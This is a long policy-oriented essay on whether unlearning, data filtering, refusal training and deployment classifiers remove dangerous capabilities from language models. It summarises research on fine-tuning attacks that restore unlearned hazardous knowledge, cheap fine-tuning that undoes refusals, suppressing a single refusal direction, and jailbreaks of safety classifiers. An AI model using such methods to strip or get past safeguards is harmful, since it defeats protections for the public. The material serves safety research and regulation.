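A low score after unlearning could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the difference precisely. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, the model's weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would have been if the answer were 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another.

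Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, since nobody can check this directly. They divided the facts the model was supposed to have lost into two unrelated groups, retrained the model on the first and asked it about the second. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model's answers about the second group improve sharply, the knowledge must have survived.

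The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, with RMU and two other unlearning methods. After this retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on facts from its original training was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so unlearning had not removed most of the knowledge. This held for the dates of historical events, general academic knowledge and a version of the WMDP questions with less overlap between them.

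The results differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the methods, accuracy reached less than 35% of the original model's, although RMU still mostly hid the birthdays instead of removing them. Newly taught facts may be learned more superficially and be easier to remove. A company could therefore make its method look much better than it is by testing it on facts it had just added.

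Failing to recover a fact in this test does not prove that the model has lost it, because a different attempt might succeed. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. It doesn't suit a skill such as programming, because practising one half of the skill helps with the other.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a less strict definition of removal, counting knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same. By that standard, RMU erases knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of it. This definition is reasonable for a chatbot whose users can only type messages, but not for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

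### How much knowledge comes back

Che, Casper and colleagues compared these two situations in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then tried to restore its biology knowledge with five kinds of specially written input and six ways of altering the model itself. The table shows the worst result for the original model and four of the methods. The last column gives a conversation score out of 10.

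| Method | WMDP biology score | After the best input | After the best alteration | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Changing only the model's inputs recovered little of the removed knowledge. Altering the model itself raised the score by at least 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model useful, and none of the fine-tuning took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, resisted much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

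Unlearning may therefore be a worthwhile safeguard for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers without letting customers fine-tune it, but it is a weak one for an open-weight model. Under a capability ban that covers capabilities that further training can bring out, most of these models would still be unlawful, even though they score close to 25% when someone just asks them the questions.

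According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous capabilities. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to write invoices might therefore restore its virology knowledge without realizing it. The EU's ban on nudification partly excuses a supplier if misuse requires "significant technical modification". Under a similar rule for hazardous knowledge, the supplier of an unlearned model might not qualify for that excuse, because fine-tuning on ten examples hardly seems significant.

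### Experiments from 2026

Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best unlearning within dozens of steps. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, present the most detailed recent tests in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl, and tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

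In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 they asked. They then offered it possible answers from a weaker model and asked it to say yes or no to each. When the correct answer was among them, the model chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model. This shows that a direct question is a poor test of whether a model still has the knowledge. It does not mean that the model gave anyone new information, because across all 159 questions the weaker model's most common suggestion was right slightly more often than Qwen3-8B's choice.

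The same happened with some versions of RMU. In eight runs, the models became much worse at ranking the correct completion of a sentence, but still identified every correct answer in the yes-or-no format. These runs also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram had decided to allow.

Proud and Fram used Perl to test the removal of a skill, because they could run the model's programs and check whether the code worked. They wanted to remove at least half of Qwen3-8B's ability in Perl while limiting the loss in two related languages, Python and Bash, to ten percentage points each. Applying RMU to all 36 layers made the losses very hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. They tried to stop five such runs in time, but in three the model lost too much Bash ability before it had lost enough Perl ability. Including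 Bash in the retain set did not help, since the same thing happened in all five runs of that test.

Applying RMU to just one layer worked in all five runs, but each model regained at least half of the lost ability after training on eight examples. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model is not enough on its own to show that an open-weight model is safe.

They also found that companies might measure unlearning on the wrong version of a model. Developers often train a model with very precise numbers and then release it with rounded ones, and the rounding can erase small changes. In two of their runs, the versions in training had lost 2.3 to 7.2 times as much of the targeted ability as the rounded copies, by one indirect measure. A company that tested only the training version could report in good faith that unlearning had worked when it had not worked in the version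 customers received. Rounding also cancelled some of the gentlest attempts to restore knowledge, but it barely affected stronger ones, so it is not a safeguard.

Some recent results are more positive. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a method that kept Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology at about 26% after three rounds of retraining. With a standard method, accuracy rose from 26% to 51%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that reduced how much knowledge a smaller Llama model recovered through retraining, although the model recovered more when the retraining included more of the target material.

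These methods deserve further testing, but earlier defences seemed to work until someone tried harder to defeat them. One of these, RepNoise, was meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings and brought the accuracy of a model treated with RepNoise back to that of the original model after fine-tuning. The credibility of a claim of lasting removal therefore depends on how many different attempts to recover the knowledge have failed, and whether the testers wanted to succeed.

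Even completely removing hazardous knowledge might not stop a model from relearning it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model can have zero mutual information with the right answers and still relearn them in one step. For example, someone could reset a network's last layer so that its output is always the same. The output would then contain no information about the answers, but the earlier layers would still compute all the features the network needs, so a single update could make it useful again. Rosati and colleagues also dispute how much protection filtering the training data gives.

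This result seems more worrying for skills than for facts. Someone who retrains a model on the answers to factual questions must already have those answers, so they gain little from getting them back. But restoring a programming skill with eight examples produces a model that can write thousands of other programs.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

The most promising approach uses *distillation*, which means training a student model to copy a teacher model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested ordinary unlearning under unrealistically favorable conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then retrained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Its outputs no longer showed knowledge of Korean,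 yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

A student with random starting weights, trained to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic experiment, where the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The starting weights seem to explain the difference. Ordinary unlearning starts with a network that can already process Korean, and only needs to change it enough to stop the Korean from appearing. A fresh student starts with no Korean and is unlikely to learn any by copying a teacher that shows none. The teacher's hidden ability is in its weights, which the student never receives.

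A company would not have a perfect teacher in practice, so Lee and colleagues used teachers that had gone through RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. The students still relearned the lost abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never had them. Distillation worked less well when the teacher was poor. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher got only 62% of additions and subtractions right, compared with 80% after the best method. Students copy their teachers' mistakes, so distillation would not repair the damage that RMU does to a model's knowledge of virology.

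Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. The student's starting weights are (1 − α) × the unlearned model's weights + α × β × random noise. When α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model. As α approaches 1, little of the old model remains, so the result is more robust but takes longer to repair. β sets the strength of the noise and mattered less than α.

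At its strongest, this method was as robust as training a new model on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power. If that proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to train, removing one dangerous skill would cost $60–80 million. The method's large practical advantage over filtering is that Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. Many companies already distil their models into cheaper ones, and the extra cost would be much smaller for them because they could unlearn the dangerous knowledge before distilling.

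These results come from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In a more realistic test on WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B with its 2 billion parameters, distillation again made both biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore. But the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. That is plausible, but testing it would require spending far more on a much larger model.

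### Facts, skills and outputs

A law that required companies to "remove" a dangerous capability could mean deleting facts, removing a skill or preventing an output. The experiments provide more evidence about some of these than others.

The evidence on unlearning facts is the strongest, and it is mostly discouraging. The usual methods leave much of a model's original knowledge in its weights, and modest retraining can recover it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that even after a fact is deleted, a model can often work it out from related facts, and proposes deleting some of those too. This would make unlearning more thorough but might also remove more of the model's useful knowledge. A chatbot with a search tool could also look up a deleted fact if it is available online.

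There is less evidence about *skills*. The experiments with Perl, Korean and arithmetic suggest that ordinary unlearning suppresses a skill without removing it, and that distillation can do better in small models. None of these experiments tested anything like manipulation. To unlearn it, a company would need a forget set of manipulative conversations and a retain set of honest teaching, advice and salesmanship, which rely on many of the same skills. Removing professional law almost halved a model's score in jurisprudence, so removing manipulation might easily make a model a worse tutor.

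Preventing an output is easier than removing the knowledge behind it, because the knowledge can remain as long as it doesn't reach the user. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes unlearning methods that change a model's weights from those that intervene only while the model is running, for instance by corrupting certain inputs. The second kind preserves general ability but may leave the knowledge intact. It could satisfy a safeguard condition for a hosted chatbot. RMU could too, since the best specially written input in tests by Che and colleagues raised the RMU-treated model's biology score to only 34%. Neither would be much use once people could download the model and retrain it.

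A legislature that wants more than suppressed outputs should therefore specify how hard a tester must try to bring the capability back. One reasonable standard would require that the unlearned model need about as much training to regain the capability as a similar model that never had it would need to acquire it. Ordinary unlearning would usually fail this test, while distillation came close to passing in small models. The law should also specify whether it forbids making a dangerous model or only supplying one. Every method here starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so a company that used any of them could comply with a ban on supplying such a model but would already have broken a ban on making one.

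## Filtering the training data so that a model never learns

If a company removes dangerous texts before it trains a model, the model never learns what they contain. Data filtering could therefore satisfy even a law against *making* a model with a particular capability, which unlearning cannot do. But the company has to choose what to remove before it knows what the model will be able to do. If a harmful ability turns up later, the company can only filter it out by training the model again from the start.

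The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary text, mostly web pages, and the others on similar text without most of the biology that might help someone make a weapon.

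### Sorting 410 million documents

Experts could not possibly read the 410 million documents in the main training set, so the filter worked in stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extracted specialised terms from 15,231 papers on the relevant biology. After dropping terms that were too common in other biology papers, the researchers had a list of 6,178.
2. A program searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
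3. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest and rejected any that seemed relevant to weapons.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers also tried a strict version that skipped ModernBERT and removed everything the word search flagged, or 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used ModernBERT only in a short final stage of training on more specialised text, where it removed 5% of the documents instead of the strict version's 9.4%.

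In one test, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, because a single missed paper might contain a crucial fact.

### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The biology questions come from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that researchers also use for unlearning. Guessing would give 25% in the first three rows.

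| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, judging each answer separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the possible answers. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come partly from clues in the answers. On the full WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, while the strictly filtered model got 39.9%. Three other models answered almost a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question, and O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of the multiple-choice row. A law that limited raw test scores could therefore ban a model for being good at guessing.

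Filtering did little harm to general ability, but the models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full biology test. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Teaching the models what they had missed

The researchers then trained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes hazardous text. So a firm that adapts a filtered model to write invoices is unlikely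 to restore its knowledge of virology by accident, whereas it might do so with an unlearned model.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which almost any determined group could afford. They think good training text would be harder to get, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Their estimate is rough, and they did not study how the quality of the text affects the result.

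Almost by definition, a well-filtered model needs as much training to gain a capability as any similar model that never had it. Models that had the capability removed after training usually need less. But even a well-filtered model would violate a capability ban that set no limit on further training, because someone with enough papers and computing power could teach it the subject.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

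A model can also use a fact it never learned if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so they could still read a paper about the facts that filtering had removed.

The researchers reply that a chatbot with a search tool adds little danger here, because people could search for the same paper themselves. This is convincing for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so for someone who needs help understanding twenty papers and deciding which of their methods to combine. A multiple-choice test about one abstract doesn't measure that kind of help.

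Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

Teaching the models false biology didn't help. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them, then added these versions to the training data of filtered models. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the false papers still taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

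A filtered model can still use facts supplied to it, so a company that keeps the model on its own servers could connect it to a database of the missing research only for approved virologists. The system those virologists use would then include knowledge that the model itself lacks.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Anthropic published its own experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. After filtering, a medium-sized model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. Its general knowledge, prose and code did not get significantly worse, though its mathematics results were noisier.

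This effect is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. Chen and colleagues could also have chosen a stricter threshold, at the risk of losing more of the ordinary chemistry and biology.

The researchers compared six ways of recognising dangerous documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it caught every harmful document and flagged no harmless ones. Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so a much smaller model with a score of 0.94 did the main search. When Claude then checked the documents the smaller model had flagged, a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

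Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents were to blame, because Claude had written them and real web pages look different. A regulator should therefore not accept a filter's accuracy on test documents as proof that it works. The regulator should instead judge the filter by the trained model's results, ideally compared with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Chen and colleagues made that comparison, but they left for later the question of how easily further training could restore the knowledge.

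OpenAI also filters some of its data. The documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell what a filter removed.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

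Any filter misses some documents, and a large model may learn a lot from a few of them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a later project with Anthropic researchers, describes a method meant to make such mistakes less harmful, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The model trains on the unwanted texts, but what it learns from them goes mainly into a small part of the network that the developer later deletes.

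Call the small part θ_forget and the rest of the network θ_retain. Training treats three groups of text differently:

- Text with a confident "unwanted" label changes only θ_forget.
- For text with a confident "harmless" label, the developer switches θ_forget off, so θ_retain learns to work without it.
- All other text can change the whole network, as in normal training.

After training, the developer sets every number in θ_forget to zero. The method tolerates labelling errors because learning tends to build on what the model has already learned. Once θ_forget holds most of the model's biology knowledge, training on an unlabelled biology article also mostly changes θ_forget.

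Shilov and colleagues first tested this on a model with 64 million parameters that read children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted it to lose its Spanish, but deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. Afterwards the model knew as much Spanish as a normal model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these two numbers *leakage*:

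965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With an ordinary filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that the method may work better on larger ones. That would help because other research suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models need more accurate filters.

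The second test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each model had to read before it was as good at the subject as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 |
| Filter that removed biology | 85 |
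| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

SGTM was as durable as the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but the model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so it is unclear whether SGTM would remove dangerous knowledge from a large one. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering when a user supplies the missing facts. Legally, SGTM resembles unlearning more than filtering, because the complete model exists until the developer deletes θ_forget. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping the complete model for trusted users such as medical researchers.

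### Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking skills from ordinary code

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. That is about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have. Before release, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the training texts and the practice tasks that the model learned from by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

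Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 57 percentage points without the filtering and by 48 with it, roughly five-sixths as much.

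Some of it may have come from hacking material that the filter missed, but general programming skill is the more likely main source. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice what its author overlooked, write a program, run it and learn from the error messages. A programmer fixing a bug does almost the same things. K3.1 Pro is very good at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot wanted to keep this ability, which many of its customers pay for.

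K3.1 Pro is also an imperfect test of keeping a model from ever learning about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts probably affected only the additional training, and K3 had already learned whatever its own data contained about hacking. Filtering a model's data from the beginning might achieve more, though the model would still learn to program.

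Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders can now test the released model but not the version trained without the filter, so they can't measure how much difference the filter made.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing a model more capable of cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. It succeeded by its own test, on which the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's result is the better guide to the danger because it is independent and measures longer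 attacks.

Shortly before the release, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and limits on tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically. The malware controls could work as a purpose ban, but the limits on vulnerability tools might cover any good coding model unless the rule depended on what a tool was made for.

### Which capabilities have a literature of their own

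Filtering works best when a capability depends on a small body of text that a computer can recognise. Much of hazardous virology, for example, appears in research papers full of terms that are rare elsewhere. Hacking has specialist texts too, but a model can acquire much of the skill from ordinary code.

| Capability | Texts that teach it | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about dangerous pathogens | Mostly specialist papers | Scores near guessing on the harder test |
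| Exploiting software flaws | Hacking material and ordinary code | 81% instead of 90.5% |
| Producing toxic text | Many kinds of web page | No consistent improvement in resistance to misuse |
| Manipulating people | Almost any text in which someone persuades someone | None of these studies tested it |
| Rating or ranking people | Almost any text that describes or judges people | None of these studies tested it |

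Of the filtering experiments, those on toxic text come closest to manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted misuse less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models further and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not general tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

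Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering out tendencies. They propose removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people, along with documents that encourage deception, to make models less able and less inclined to deceive. They have not tested this, and the results on toxic text give some reason for doubt. Even if it worked, it would mainly address models that deceive people on their own initiative. It would do little to stop a salesman from getting a frightening pitch, since that takes only a model that writes well and follows instructions.

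Manipulative text would be hard to filter out of the training data. The sentence "the price goes up on Friday" is useful information if it is true and false urgency if it isn't, and a filter usually can't distinguish the two. Charity appeals, novels about swindlers, political speeches and articles that warn pensioners about fraud all show how to influence people. A chatbot trained without any of those fraud warnings would be worse at helping a pensioner who had just received a suspicious call. In the political experiments, models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of relevant facts, so a thorough filter would have to remove much of what makes a chatbot useful.

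Tenant scoring is even harder to filter out, because a model can learn it without any texts about tenants. It can learn to compare people from school reports, job references and sports commentary, and the landlord supplies the facts about his tenants in the prompt. A model trained without any guides to tenant screening would still rank them for him, though its rankings would probably be a little less conventional.

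## Refusal training and filters on deployed models

Filtering training data and unlearning work poorly on skills as general as programming and persuasion. A company that leaves such a skill in its model can still try to control who uses it and for what. It can train the model to decline some requests, and add filters, account checks and monitoring. A strict capability ban would still apply because the model keeps the skill. If a rule instead allows the skill on condition that the company has safeguards, a hosted chatbot's compliance may depend almost entirely on these measures.

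### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for malware. To change this, a company first trains it on example requests paired with good replies. If the request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make that refusal more likely. People or another AI model then grade several of the model's own replies, and further training makes replies like the highly graded ones more likely. The company also includes harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, so that the model doesn't refuse every request containing the word "kill".

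The grades depend only on the reply. A model that had lost the ability to write malware would get the same grade as one that still had it but refused, so this training does not favour removing the ability. That is why the model Proud and Fram trained to refuse geography questions could still pick out most of the right answers.

Refusals can also be easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less. A shop that adapts a model to answer questions about deliveries might weaken the model's refusals by accident.

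Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared refusal-trained models with the originals, and measured how differently the two predicted each successive word of a harmful reply:

D_KL( π_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_original(· | x, y_<k) )

Here *x* is the request, *y_<k* is the part of the reply before position *k*, and π gives the probability of each possible next word. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was large for the first few words and much smaller after that, so training had mainly changed how the models began their replies. A model with no refusal training usually went on to refuse if the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal. The researchers made the protection more durable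 by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

Other work suggests that a model's refusals are separate from its knowledge. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in the model's activations. Suppressing that direction stopped most refusals and did little damage to the model's other abilities.

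OpenAI has tried to make refusals less superficial by training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this made models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is an improvement, but the training changes the model's conduct and leaves the knowledge in its weights.

### Filters around the model

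A *classifier* is an AI system that sorts text into categories. One classifier can check a user's request, and another can check the reply as the model generates it and stop it if it becomes dangerous. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a company can replace them without retraining the model. They also still work when a user has bypassed the model's refusal training.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), mostly against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters reduced the success rate of a set of automated *jailbreaks* (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier version, no one found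 a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every harmful request in a field. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers reduced the compute needed for filtering with a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

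Even a fraction of a percentage point in a filter's false-positive rate matters because most users are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of the rest, it would stop about 500 harmless requests.

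Filters also work better when the company limits the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who made a hundred would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that monitors use can notice the pattern after ten attempts and suspend the account. Identity checks make it harder for the same person to return under another name.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. But the expert time needed to get past the biological safeguards rose about fortyfold, from minutes to hours, between two models released six months apart. Such safeguards will stop most people who are merely curious or angry, but probably not a skilled team with a week to work on it.

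### One model under two names

Anthropic relies heavily on these outer layers for its most capable public model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing security work or biomedical research can apply for it through two verification programmes.

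Earlier in the year, Anthropic judged the first Mythos model too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released a public version called Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Somebody soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and the model went offline. By 1 July it was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This figure is reassuring about that technique but doesn't measure how well the classifier would block techniques nobody had tried yet. In its September system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

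When Fable's safeguards flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. This is gentler than a refusal, since a student asking about viruses still gets an answer. But the fallback model needs protection too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

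Users also need to know when the switch happens. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests at the June launch and changed course after criticism. Customers who don't know about a switch may blame the model for a bad answer, and testers may underestimate what it can do.

### Where Anthropic drew the line on hacking

In a post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

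| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, turning flaws into working attacks | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
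| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second group is hard for any filter to classify. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers do much of what a criminal does. Anthropic concedes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a classifier often can't tell from the conversation. Fable therefore blocks both testers and criminals, and Anthropic relies on the verification programmes to tell them apart.

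Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks in the third group a safety margin. A request in a sensitive area has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more ordinary work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

In *AI #173*, written while Fable 5 was offline, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive capability this finely. In his view, people will get around the classifiers unless Anthropic stops trying to block such requests or removes most of Fable's ability to code.

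The safeguards' drawbacks give this argument some support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. That is far more often than 0.05% of traffic, although the two figures have different units and cover different subjects. According to paddo, the cyber safeguards caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on one coding benchmark, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. But these drawbacks are far smaller than the loss of coding ability that Mowshowitz thought necessary. Fable 5.2 still led every rival on both coding tests in Anthropic's comparison, and it scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

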